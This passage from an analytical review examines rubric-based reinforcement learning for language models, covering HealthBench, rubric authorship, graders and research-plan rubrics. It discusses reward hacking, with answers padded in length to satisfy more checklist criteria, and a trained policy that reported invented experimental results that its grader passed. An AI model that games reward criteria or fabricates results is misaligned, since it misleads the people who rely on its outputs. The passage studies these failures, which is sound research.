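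Like the work of Ye and colleagues, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes its 4,000 training and 1,000 test conversations from HealthBench and divides them at random. A better design would set aside all the conversations of some physicians for testing.

The shared authors can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues gained nearly 33 points on the physicians' test with rubrics that no physician had written, compared with 35 for the best run of Ye and colleagues. It seems more likely that the physicians and the models agree on much of what makes a good medical answer, although the models that wrote the rubrics may also have absorbed something of HealthBench's style, since it had been public for months.

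### Longer answers

A longer answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. In the frozen-grader run, the model's outputs grew longer as its reward rose, until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens. Both models reached the limit within 700 to 800 steps, the self-graded one sooner. The self-graded model's score on HealthBench Hard kept rising afterwards, so at least its later gains must have come from something other than length.

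The trained model lost points for communication quality as its answers became less concise and harder to read. The tetanus answer grew from four numbered sections to fifteen. In another example, an Italian speaker asked how ultrasound and hormone treatment in IVF differ between Italy and the United States. The trained model's answer included a wide comparison table and lost 5 points under a criterion against tables that need horizontal scrolling on a small screen.

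Other training runs on HealthBench show the same growth. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The paper's analysis of 500 prompts found that longer answers met more of the criteria requiring something to be present, while length had almost no relation to meeting criteria requiring something to be absent. This is a correlation, but a rubric that mostly lists things to include does give a policy an incentive to write more.

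NAVER's researchers came closer to isolating the cause. They trained a model on one set of rubrics in two ways, once with a separate verdict on each criterion, as Ye and colleagues did, and once with a single overall rating from the grader. They also adjusted the scores for length with OpenAI's formula,

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of characters in the final answer. For HealthBench Hard, $c$ is 0.0000784, so every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost 7.84 points out of 100. With separate verdicts the model scored 56.19 before the adjustment and 3.82 after it. With overall ratings it scored 50.50 and 31.94. The difference implies average answers of about 8,700 characters in the first case and 4,400 in the second. The researchers suggest that an overall rating stops rising once further additions no longer impress the grader, whereas separate verdicts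 reward every additional point.

Ye and colleagues published no length-adjusted scores. The adjustment would cancel their entire gain, from 0.147 to 0.500, only if the trained model's answers averaged about 4,500 characters longer than the original model's. Given NAVER's result with the same kind of scoring, that is quite possible. However, the adjustment is a convention, and it penalizes useful detail as much as padding.

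Long answers are also avoidable. Zhu and colleagues tested two changes: deducting points for wrong statements instead of treating them like omissions, and using a second grader to break ties. Of the variants they compared, the one with both changes wrote the shortest answers and scored highest on HealthBench Hard.

### HealthBench Hard since GPT-5

In September 2025, Ye and colleagues could report that a 32-billion-parameter open model had beaten GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest. The comparison was generous to their model, which had trained on the rest of the benchmark, and it is now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026 the order of the leading models depended on whether one adjusted for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives these scores for models answering without a reasoning phase, out of 100:

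| Model | Unadjusted | Length-adjusted | Implied average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 characters |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 characters |
| Gemma-4-31B, the base of KMed-31B | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 characters |

With reasoning, KMed-31B reached 51.48 before length adjustment and Claude Opus 5 reached 42.26. The grader was GPT-5-mini, so none of these scores can be compared with GPT-5's 0.462. The *HealthBench Hard* page on LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an unadjusted score of 31.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, well below NAVER's figure for the same model. The page ranks models by their length-adjusted scores.

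## Expert-written and model-written rubrics on the same medical prompts

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric authors on the same prompts, with the same policy and grader. Their results weaken the claim that rubric authorship limits what a policy can learn, because rubrics from an author that had no more knowledge than the grader produced most of the improvement.

### Six training signals and six authors

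Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In one run, they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's ideal answers. In the other five, they used GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and varied only the information it received for rating each answer from 1 to 10.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the ideal answers | 20.4% |
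| Rating with no rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, author saw only the prompt | 32.0% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, author also saw the reference answer | 35.9% |

A second experiment used about 4,000 training conversations to compare six rubric authors, all of which saw only the prompt. The last column gives the gain over plain rating's 23.9%.

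| Author | HealthBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 8.8 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 32.4% | 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% | 7.2 |

### Where the twelve points come from

Rubrics written by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, give a result 8 points above plain rating. Using a stronger model with a reference answer adds about 4 points, for the best result of 12 points above plain rating. GPT-4o without the reference adds 2.3 points over Qwen-7B-Instruct.

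The GPT-4o-mini row is the most informative because the same model wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. Its rubrics can't have contained medical knowledge that the grader lacked, yet they still raised the score by 8.8 points. A grader can apparently get most of the benefit of a rubric by writing its own criteria before seeing any answers.

Gunjal and colleagues attribute the advantage of rubrics to their finer detail and clarity, which seems right but incomplete. Without a rubric, a grader has to decide again what matters for each of the 16 answers in a group, and a fluent answer may influence that decision. A rubric keeps the standard the same across the group. Ratings given without a rubric may also bunch together, which would leave GRPO few differences to learn from. Both explanations are guesses, but neither requires the rubric's author to know more medicine.

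HealthBench also favours policies trained on rubrics, because it scores answers against checklists. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, doesn't have this problem. Gunjal and colleagues trained separate policies for it on about 20,000 science prompts. Plain rating gave 34.1% accuracy, and model-written rubrics with the same kind of rating gave 36.6% or 38.6%, depending on which model wrote them. The gain on this knowledge test is smaller than on HealthBench and much less certain, because the standard deviations over four evaluations ranged from 1.0 to 4.1 points.

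The trained policy may also have outscored the model that wrote its rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.6% when Gunjal and colleagues tested it directly on HealthBench. If the same model wrote the rubrics in the author comparison, as the name suggests, the policy ended up about 8 points above it. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude's rubrics. However, the grader in the Qwen comparison, GPT-4o-mini, was a different and probably stronger model, so Qwen's rubrics may have worked partly by helping the grader apply its own knowledge in a structured way.

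The form of a rubric can't account for all 8 points, because a rubric with generic criteria does much worse. Gunjal and colleagues tried four generic criteria on a larger set of about 20,000 medical prompts, with the training code adding up the verdicts. These criteria gave 24.7%, compared with 24.9% for plain rating. On the HealthBench prompts they gave 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for full instance-specific rubrics. The 29.0% is about 5 points above the 23.9% for plain rating, although those two figures come from different sets of runs.

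Breaking a judgement into parts therefore helps only somewhat unless the parts suit the prompt. The rubric's author contributes mainly by deciding what the particular patient or question requires. This takes knowledge, but a 7-billion-parameter model has enough of it to produce most of the gain.

Other details of the rubrics mattered less. The policy scored 35.6% with only the criteria labelled Essential, 37.6% without the weights, and 38.4% without the pitfalls, slightly better than with the full rubric. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that o3-mini, which wrote these rubrics, could not anticipate the mistakes a policy would make, and that doing so often takes human intuition and expertise. If they are right, a physician would add more by listing mistakes than by listing what a good answer includes.

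### What the reference answer adds

The rubric author's information had its clearest effect when it included the reference answer. The trained policy scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics could see that answer, up from 32.0% when it could not. The training prompts, policy and grader were the same in both cases. The rubric-writing model seems to have been the same too, since rubrics that o3-mini wrote without the reference led to a similar score of 32.4% in the second experiment.

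The physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%, about a point less than the rubrics o3-mini wrote with a reference answer. This doesn't show that o3-mini writes better rubrics than physicians, because the reference answer was itself associated with physicians, so expert knowledge may have entered both sets. The comparison also favoured the physicians, because the same group wrote the rubrics for the test. Even so, their rubrics gave a score only 0.6 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote from the prompt alone.

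How the reference answer is used in training seems to matter more than whether it is used. Copying the ideal answers gave 20.4%, rating responses against them gave 31.7%, and turning them into rubrics gave 35.9%. The first gain also involves a change from imitation to reinforcement learning, so it can't be attributed only to how the answers were used. The second gain is a cleaner comparison, but it didn't recur on the 20,000 medical prompts, where rating against the reference gave 31.6%, and rubrics written from the reference gave 31.1% when written by o3-mini and 31.9% when written by GPT-4o.

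An early version of the paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, which overstates a difference of 32.0% to 31.7%.

### Who wrote the reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues use "expert" more loosely than it first appears. They describe HealthBench's prompts as coming with expert-written answers, but they also say that 4,203 of the 5,000 have an ideal answer "vetted by licensed clinicians". A clinician who vets an answer may not have written it, so we can safely say that clinicians approved HealthBench's reference answers, but not that they wrote every one unaided.

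The 20,000 medical prompts come from four existing collections of questions, including medical-o1-reasoning-SFT and SCP-116K. Gunjal and colleagues used the answers in those collections as a "proxy for human expertise". They say elsewhere that a reference answer may come from a human or a stronger language model, but they don't give the proportions. The bicarbonate rubric belongs to this dataset. Its recommended dose of 150 mEq may have come from a clinician or a model, so a policy that learns the dose isn't necessarily learning from an expert.

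The 3.9 points gained from the reference answer on the HealthBench prompts probably reflect something clinicians contributed, though that could be their taste in answers as much as their medical knowledge. A similar gain on the larger dataset could be ordinary distillation from one model to another through a rubric.

### How much of this could be noise

The two experiments used slightly different training data. The 35.9% for o3-mini with a reference appears in both sets of results, which suggests that Gunjal and colleagues carried it over from the experiment with 3,500 conversations and compared it with policies trained on 4,000. The 500 extra conversations probably had only a small effect, but many of the differences between rubric authors are also small.

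The main results for methods and authors have no error bars. If scores on individual conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only an assumption, the standard error of the average over 1,000 conversations would be just under 1 point. Comparisons between policies are somewhat more precise because all the policies answered the same conversations, but a difference of 1 point could still easily be chance.

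Training adds further variation, since two runs with the same settings can produce different policies. Gunjal and colleagues report two scores for o3-mini's rubrics with a reference, 35.9% and 37.2%, for what seems to be the same setup. The margin given for the second score is only 0.005 points, which is too small to include the variation between training runs. A policy trained with model-written rubrics on medical prompts and graded by GPT-4o-mini scored 27.9% in one comparison and 31.1% or 31.9% in another. Some settings may have differed, but a reader can't tell which.

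The paper's headline figures also changed between versions. In the early version, the best relative improvement over plain rating was 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA Diamond. In the abstract Gunjal and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, the figures are 31% and 7%.

Repeating every run with different random seeds would have helped. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, which splits HealthBench similarly, averages its training results over five seeds.

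The gain from the reference answer is probably real. The 8-point gain with a small author is too large for this kind of variation to explain, and the gain appears with all six authors, which is close to repeating the result. The ranking of the authors is much weaker evidence. Qwen-7B-Instruct scored higher than Qwen-32B-Instruct, and the 1.1-point difference between physicians and o3-mini does not show which is better.

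### Changing the grader

The grader comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, which kept the synthetic medical rubrics the same, covered four models in all.

| Grader during training | Without rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |

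The smallest grader gained the most, as expected if rubrics make up for a grader's weaknesses. With a rubric, it trained a better policy than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter graders did, which is hard to explain except by chance. Gunjal and colleagues also argue that rubrics make the choice of grader matter less. The effect is slight in these results, since scores span 3.4 points across graders without rubrics and 2.9 with them.

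That 2.9-point span is almost the same as the 3.1-point span between the best and worst authors in the earlier experiment. If the author set the limit and the grader hardly mattered, the span for authors should be clearly larger. The two experiments used different prompts and compared different models, so the match may be a coincidence, but they give no reason to think that the author matters more.

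Who wrote the rubric might have mattered more under a different scoring method. On the 20,000 medical prompts, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote with a reference answer in view. When the training code added up separate verdicts on each criterion, the policies scored 29.8% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 25.6% with o3-mini's, a gap of 4.2 points. When the grader gave a single overall rating, they scored 31.9% and 31.1%, a gap of less than a point.

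This makes sense because a grader that gives a single rating can go beyond the author's list. The comparison of six authors seems to have used single ratings, so it may understate how much the author matters under a weighted sum. Which author is better also depends on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini's rubrics did better than GPT-4o's under both scoring methods.

### Physicians who revise a model's draft

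If a model can write a usable rubric, a physician's time may be better spent correcting it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClinAlign* with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, three physicians chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from both answers and the majority's choice, and physicians revised it until two of them agreed on it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on both the draft and the revised rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

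Physicians also helped them distil the revised rubrics into 119 general principles. Under one principle, the model should state its limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis when a case needs an in-person examination. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write a third set of rubrics for the same questions.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
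|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Written from the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |

The drafts produced 6.3 of the 10.4 points that the revised rubrics gained on HealthBench, and 16.0 of the 17.7 points on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.1 knew which answer the physicians preferred when it wrote the drafts, so they partly reflected the physicians' judgment. The physicians who revised them had little time to add much. They spent 632 hours in all, or just over five minutes per question, and three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of revision.

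Training on medical rubrics raised creative writing scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, by 37 points or more. The physicians' revisions added 4.8 points there, slightly more than the 4.1 they added on HealthBench, and medical knowledge could not explain that gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the revisions removed ambiguity and corrected badly specified criteria, which would make the rewards more reliable for any skill they train.

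The medical reasoning scores are the best evidence here that expert knowledge matters. GPT-5.1's draft rubrics produced no improvement, while the physicians' revisions raised scores by 6.9 points. Yet the drafts did better than the revisions on safety and ethics, so one would want to see both results replicated before relying on either. The rubrics written from the principles matched the physicians' revisions on HealthBench, although no physician had checked them question by question. General principles contain few facts about particular conditions, so much of what the physicians contributed must have been guidance on how to answer.

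*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 29 general criteria derived from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. On tasks that involve health data, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5% with these criteria, 32.1% with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 27.8% with a single criterion about following instructions. Only 477 HealthBench conversations are in this category, and the test used only some of them, so the 2.4-point difference between physician-derived and model-written criteria could well be noise.

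One of their examples shows what the general criteria taught. A user asks Qwen3-32B to turn a few lines about a child's ear infection into a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. The original model adds possible examination findings that nobody had reported and scores −0.25. After training, the model scores 0.82. It now reports only what the user supplied, which takes no new medical knowledge.

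These general criteria succeeded where the generic list of Gunjal and colleagues did badly, probably because a model first rated each criterion's relevance to the prompt and kept only the relevant ones, about 11 of the 29 on average. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with all 29 criteria on every prompt, it scored 5.1%, compared with 34.5% after selection. The policy's prompt also contained the criteria during training, so a long list of irrelevant criteria may have interfered with its responses directly as well as distorting its rewards.

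## Rubrics extracted from research papers and technical reports

Given a document to read, a model can write a rubric about something it doesn't know. Goel and colleagues had a model write rubrics from research papers, and Bhattarai and colleagues did the same with technical reports. The model only had to find the knowledge in the document and write it down. The policies trained on these rubrics both improved a good deal, but much of what they learned seems to be how to answer well in general, which doesn't depend on any particular document.

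### From a paper to a rubric

In Goel and colleagues' work, a researcher describes a goal and its constraints, and the model proposes a method, experiments and controls in at most 750 words. Carrying out every plan to test it would be far too slow, so the team judged plans by standards taken from research others had already finished.

Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, reads a paper and picks out up to three of the paper's new ideas. For each idea, it writes a goal, which describes the problem the researchers faced before they had the idea, and 15 criteria that any good plan should meet. Its instructions rule out criteria about results, which no planner could predict, and about minor details of the paper's method, because other methods may work just as well. The goal must not reveal the criteria. Llama-4-Maverick then writes a reference plan using both the paper and the criteria.

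Claude-4-Sonnet cuts the 15 criteria to 10, scores the goal, the criteria and the reference plan, and keeps the best set from each paper. The machine learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals from papers at the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and 685 test goals from papers that the conferences singled out for presentation. Two other parts cover medical papers and arXiv preprints from eight quantitative subjects.

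In training, Qwen3-30B-A3B writes eight plans for each goal, and a frozen copy of the model grades them using the criteria and the reference plan. For every criterion, the grader also checks seven general guidelines, which Goel and colleagues based mainly on known weaknesses in research ideas written by models. Among other things, the guidelines require a plan to be specific, justify its choices and avoid needless cost. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of the seven guidelines. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds the word limit.

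For the goal about improving software documentation for language models, the first five criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The other five come from the paper. One requires the system to learn by trial and error, and another to try out a wide range of uses. Claude-4-Sonnet passed the untrained model's plan on four criteria, all among the first five. That plan relied on logging whatever calls models happened to make, so the paper could have added the idea of deliberate experiments.

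Criteria that only repeat the goal add no new information. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PaperGym* that when the question and the criteria come from the same content, a policy can earn its reward by paraphrasing the question. They therefore write the question from a paper's aims and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. By their measure, 3.7% of criteria leak into the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. With the same training recipe, models trained on their dataset won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while models trained on RubricHub Science, another rubric dataset, won 28.2%. The datasets also differ in their questions, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

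### The experts' verdict

For 100 of the machine learning test goals, 25 experts compared a plan by the trained model with one by the initial model. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment. After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, Goel and colleagues hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into such a model.

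The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. When all three experts agreed, they preferred its plan 31 times and the initial model's twice. Training raised the average rating only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with minor mistakes. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met the requirements better, but they preferred the initial model's plans for feasibility and, by a smaller margin, for clarity. Goel and colleagues suspect that their grader was poor at judging whether a plan was economical.

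The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so Llama-4-Maverick evidently read the papers competently. But the experts would presumably have given the same rating to a criterion that only repeats the goal, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the papers contributed.

The experts judged that the initial model's plans met 73.8% of the individual criteria and the trained model's plans met 79.8%, counting a criterion as met if a plan addressed it even imperfectly. Since the initial model already covered most of what the rubrics required, the experts probably preferred the trained model's plans less for new content than for how well they handled requirements that both models' plans covered.

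### Policies that outscored the rubric's author

Three stronger models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, graded plans for the full set of machine learning test goals. They applied the seven guidelines much more strictly than the experts did, so their scores are far lower. The table averages the three judges' scores and gives the percentage of criteria met.

| Model | Before training | After training |
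|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, the rubrics' author | 10.3 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 46.5 | Not applicable |

Llama-4-Maverick met only 10.3% of the criteria when it planned without the paper. Three of the four policies scored higher before any training, and all four did afterwards, so the author model's own planning ability was not the limit. The authorship claim holds here only if the paper counts as part of the author. That version is hard to test, because nobody knows how a plan that used everything in the paper would score.

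The trained Qwen3-4B also outscored its grader, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B, by 28.3% to 25.6%. The authorship claim is meant to explain results like this, and the rubrics may well be the reason for this one.

The four policies learned from the same rubrics with the same grader, yet their final scores range from 16.7% to 31.4%. Some trained for 100 steps and others for 200, but most of the spread must come from the policies themselves. Llama-3.1-8B started well behind Gemma-3-4B and finished ahead of it. Goel and colleagues think Llama's early plans were too vague and that training taught it to give more detail about its choices, which sounds like elicitation.

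None of the policies came close to meeting all the rubric criteria. The trained Qwen3-30B-A3B roughly matched Grok-4, a much larger model, but closed little more than a quarter of its gap to GPT-5-Thinking. GPT-5-Thinking was one of the judges, though the other two also ranked it first. Goel and colleagues ended the main run at step 100 because, after that, the training grader's scores kept rising while a stronger grader's did not. At that point the policy still failed more than two thirds of the criteria, so the training grader stopped it from learning more from them.

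### Better than the reference plans

Goel and colleagues ran further experiments with Qwen3-4B as the policy to find out which parts of the method mattered. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans on a separate set of validation goals. The final row of the table uses the full method's settings, except where the table notes a penalty.

| Plans graded | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 12.0% |
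| Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the reference plans | 3.4% |
| The reference plans themselves | 24.1% |
| GRPO with the papers' criteria only | 19.8% |
| GRPO with the seven guidelines only | 20.9% |
| GRPO with both, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3% |
| GRPO with both and no such penalty | 29.7% |

Training the policy to copy the reference plans made it much worse, although those plans were twice as good as its own. It picked up Llama-4-Maverick's style, down to the first word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. Ye and colleagues saw a similar sharp decline when they fine-tuned their model on HealthBench's ideal answers.

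With the full method, the policy met 29.7% of the criteria, more than the reference plans did. Those plans are summaries by Llama-4-Maverick, and Goel and colleagues found them vague, with important details and reasons missing. The result therefore doesn't mean that a 4-billion-parameter model planned better than the researchers whose papers it trained on. A more careful summary might well have beaten the policy, but Goel's team didn't test one.

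Llama-4-Maverick wrote the reference plans with the paper and its own criteria in view, and Claude-4-Sonnet favoured sets whose reference plan scored well, but the plans still met fewer than a quarter of the criteria. Llama-4-Maverick was evidently much better at listing what a plan needs than at writing such a plan in 750 words. Training a model to imitate its plans did harm, while using its criteria to grade the model's own plans helped.

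The reference plans may also have helped the grader slightly. In two runs with Qwen3-4B as its own grader, the policy scored 21.7% with the reference plan given to the grader and 20.0% without it. Each score has a margin of 0.8 points, so the benefit is uncertain. Replacing that grader with Qwen3-30B-A3B while keeping the drift penalty raised the score to 23.3%.

The full method gained 17.7 points, and the papers seem to account for a little less than half of that. The papers' criteria alone gained 7.8 points. The guidelines, which are the same for every goal and contain nothing from the papers, took the policy from 12.0% to 20.9% on their own, half of the full gain. Together, the two separate gains nearly add up to the full gain.

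However, the split depends on which run is used for comparison. The published table lists both of these runs under the run without the drift penalty, but Goel and colleagues never say whether these runs also omitted it. If they kept the penalty, the right comparison is 23.3%. The guidelines alone would then account for nearly four fifths of the gain, and adding the papers' criteria to them would be worth only 2.4 points instead of 8.8. Both runs also ended at step 100, while the full run ended at step 200, but this matters less because the researchers chose each stopping point for its validation score.

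The test favours the guidelines, because a criterion counts as met only if the plan also follows them. But the grader's usual prompt includes the reference plan, and if the run with guidelines alone kept it, some of the papers' content still reached the policy. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

A separate comparison suggests that the papers' criteria helped somewhat. Model judges compared whole plans using the experts' instructions, without seeing a rubric, and preferred the full method's plans to those from the guidelines alone in 63.4% of cases. But on feasibility, they preferred the full method's plans in only 16.2% of cases. Adding requirements from the papers seems to make plans more thorough but harder to carry out.

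A rubric can also omit a requirement that a human reader would take for granted. One test goal asks for an experiment on whether a model gets better at school maths if its training data include mistakes and their corrections. The trained Qwen3-4B's plan reports findings from this experiment, including significance levels, although nobody had run it. Claude-4-Sonnet passed the plan on eight of the ten criteria, compared with four for the untrained model's plan. None of the ten forbids invented results, and Llama-4-Maverick, which was instructed not to write criteria about results, may not have accounted for the possibility.

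### Training in one field and testing in another

Goel and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on each part of the dataset and tested the copies on the other parts. The scores below are again averages over the three judges. The table omits the arXiv-trained model's scores on machine learning goals because the published figures are identical to its arXiv scores, probably by mistake.

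| Training papers | Machine learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| arXiv preprints | Omitted | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| Medical | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

Training on medical papers raised scores on the machine learning goals by 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for training on machine learning papers. Medical papers contain little about designing machine learning experiments, so facts from them are unlikely to explain most of the 4.2-point gain. The gain more likely came from the seven guidelines, which all the training runs shared, and from requirements common to all empirical sciences, such as controls and fair comparisons.

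Medical training even led to better results on the arXiv goals than arXiv training did. Goel and colleagues speculate that preprints make poorer training material because no reviewer has filtered them. The test preprints date from August and September 2025, after the models were released, so they can't have been in the models' original training data.

On the medical goals, by contrast, training on medical papers added 5.4 points, compared with 1.6 for machine learning papers and 1.3 for preprints. The medical rubrics apparently taught some things specific to medicine, whether facts or the conventions of medical studies. The medical run also lasted 140 steps instead of 100, which may account for part of the difference.

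No experts compared plans outside machine learning, and the model judges disagreed about them. In comparisons of whole plans, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained models' plans for both medical and arXiv goals, while Claude-4-Sonnet preferred them in only 28.5% of the medical comparisons and 29.3% of the arXiv ones. Claude-4-Sonnet's disagreement may not mean much, since it had agreed with the experts' majority only half the time on the machine learning goals, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking, but only experts in those other fields could settle which plans are better.

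Goel and colleagues say that their training "may be viewed as eliciting" an ability to plan research that the model already had. The transfer from medicine and the experts' finding that the model's plans before training already addressed most of the criteria both fit this view. They suggest teaching new planning skills with training methods that use the grader's written criticisms as well as its scores.

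### Rubrics from technical reports

Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with about 100,000 documents from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which first describes a document's genre, main contribution and central concepts, and then writes questions and rubrics together. Each rubric has 5 to 10 weighted criteria, with required elements, expected keywords and a scoring guide. A question must make sense without the document and test understanding more than recall. Automatic checks discard incomplete entries, but they don't test whether the criteria are correct.

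The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, is given only the question and writes 32 answers. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the rubric's author, grades them using the rubric and the source passage. The document can therefore affect the reward both through the rubric's criteria and through what the grader finds in the passage when applying them. If the policy learns a fact from the document, that fact may have come from the grader rather than the rubric's author.

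On held-out questions, the untrained policy earned 26.1% of the available points. Fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents raised this to 41.8%, while GRPO raised it to 71.7%, almost three times the gain. Fine-tuning on answers helped here, unlike in the experiments of Goel and colleagues, perhaps because an answer to a technical question is easier to learn from than a vague plan.

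After training with GRPO, the policy scored close to GPT-OSS-120B on these questions. This looks more like a limit set by the rubric author than anything in the work on research plans, where every trained policy beat the model that wrote its rubrics. But GPT-OSS-120B wrote the questions it was answering, and a model from the same family graded the answers. A policy that had learned to produce the kind of answer this model family grades highly would also score close to GPT-OSS-120B.

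Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used the same grader in training and testing, the policy may have learned to score well with that grader in particular. They ran the training once, did not measure how much results vary, and had no humans check the verdicts. They also set no penalty for length, so part of the gain may come from longer answers that mention more of the expected keywords.

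### Facts or habits

The policy never trained on the held-out rubrics, so it can't have learned from them any fact that only a held-out document contains. Some documents may appear in both the training and held-out sets, because the researchers split the data by question and a document can supply several. This overlap is probably small, since there are roughly as many questions as documents. The policy still earned nearly three quarters of the points. Most of the reward must therefore be for facts it already knew, facts that many reports share, or a better way of answering, all of which a policy can apply to an unfamiliar document.

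Bhattarai and colleagues expected habits to transfer, and to check this they tested the policy on four benchmarks unrelated to their documents: GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition problems), GPQA Main, and GPQA Diamond (a selection of the harder questions in GPQA Main).

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained with GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% | 0.91 |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% | 2.82 |
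| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% | 8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | 8.08 |

They attribute the larger gains on GPQA to its resemblance to the technical questions in training. That is reasonable, but GPQA is also the benchmark where scientific facts help most, and the training documents are full of them. If the policy had mainly learned to justify its steps and respect constraints, one would expect more progress on MATH, where the untrained model failed half the problems.

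Almost any training in careful answering might have produced some of the gain on GPQA. The untrained policy scored about 25%, the same as guessing on four-option questions. The questions may simply have been too hard for it, but it may also have failed at something basic that such training would help with, such as reading every option or ending with a clear choice. The samples are also small. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 16 more correct answers out of 198, and those questions also count towards GPQA Main. The gain on GSM8K is 12 answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

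The fine-tuned model was trained on answers based on the same documents, so testing it on GPQA could have helped to show whether any gain by the GRPO policy came from facts or habits. Bhattarai and colleagues tested it only on the rubrics. If it had done no better than the untrained model on GPQA while the GRPO policy improved, facts from the documents would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

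They propose a different experiment, in which the rubric author writes quantitative questions with criteria for setting up equations, checking units and verifying the final answer. If the gains on maths benchmarks then grew, that would be good evidence that an author's choice of criteria determines which habits a policy acquires, even when the author supplies no facts that are new to the policy.

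## Using the rubric as a teacher instead of a scoring sheet

In most experiments so far, the policy learned about the rubric only through its scores. Letting a model read the rubric is a more direct way to find out what the author's text can teach. Rezaei and colleagues let a model read the rubric, then trained it to answer as if it had read the rubric, with no grader in the training loop. This worked about as well as ordinary rubric-based training, but both methods gave the trained models only a small part of the benefit of reading the rubric.

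### What a rubric is worth to a model that reads it

Four models answered 4,000 medical and 4,000 science prompts from RubricHub, a dataset of model-written rubrics. They answered each prompt once without its rubric and once with it, and GPT-5.4-mini graded both answers. The scores are percentages of the available points.

| Model | Medical, prompt only | Medical, with rubric | Science, prompt only | Science, with rubric |
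|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
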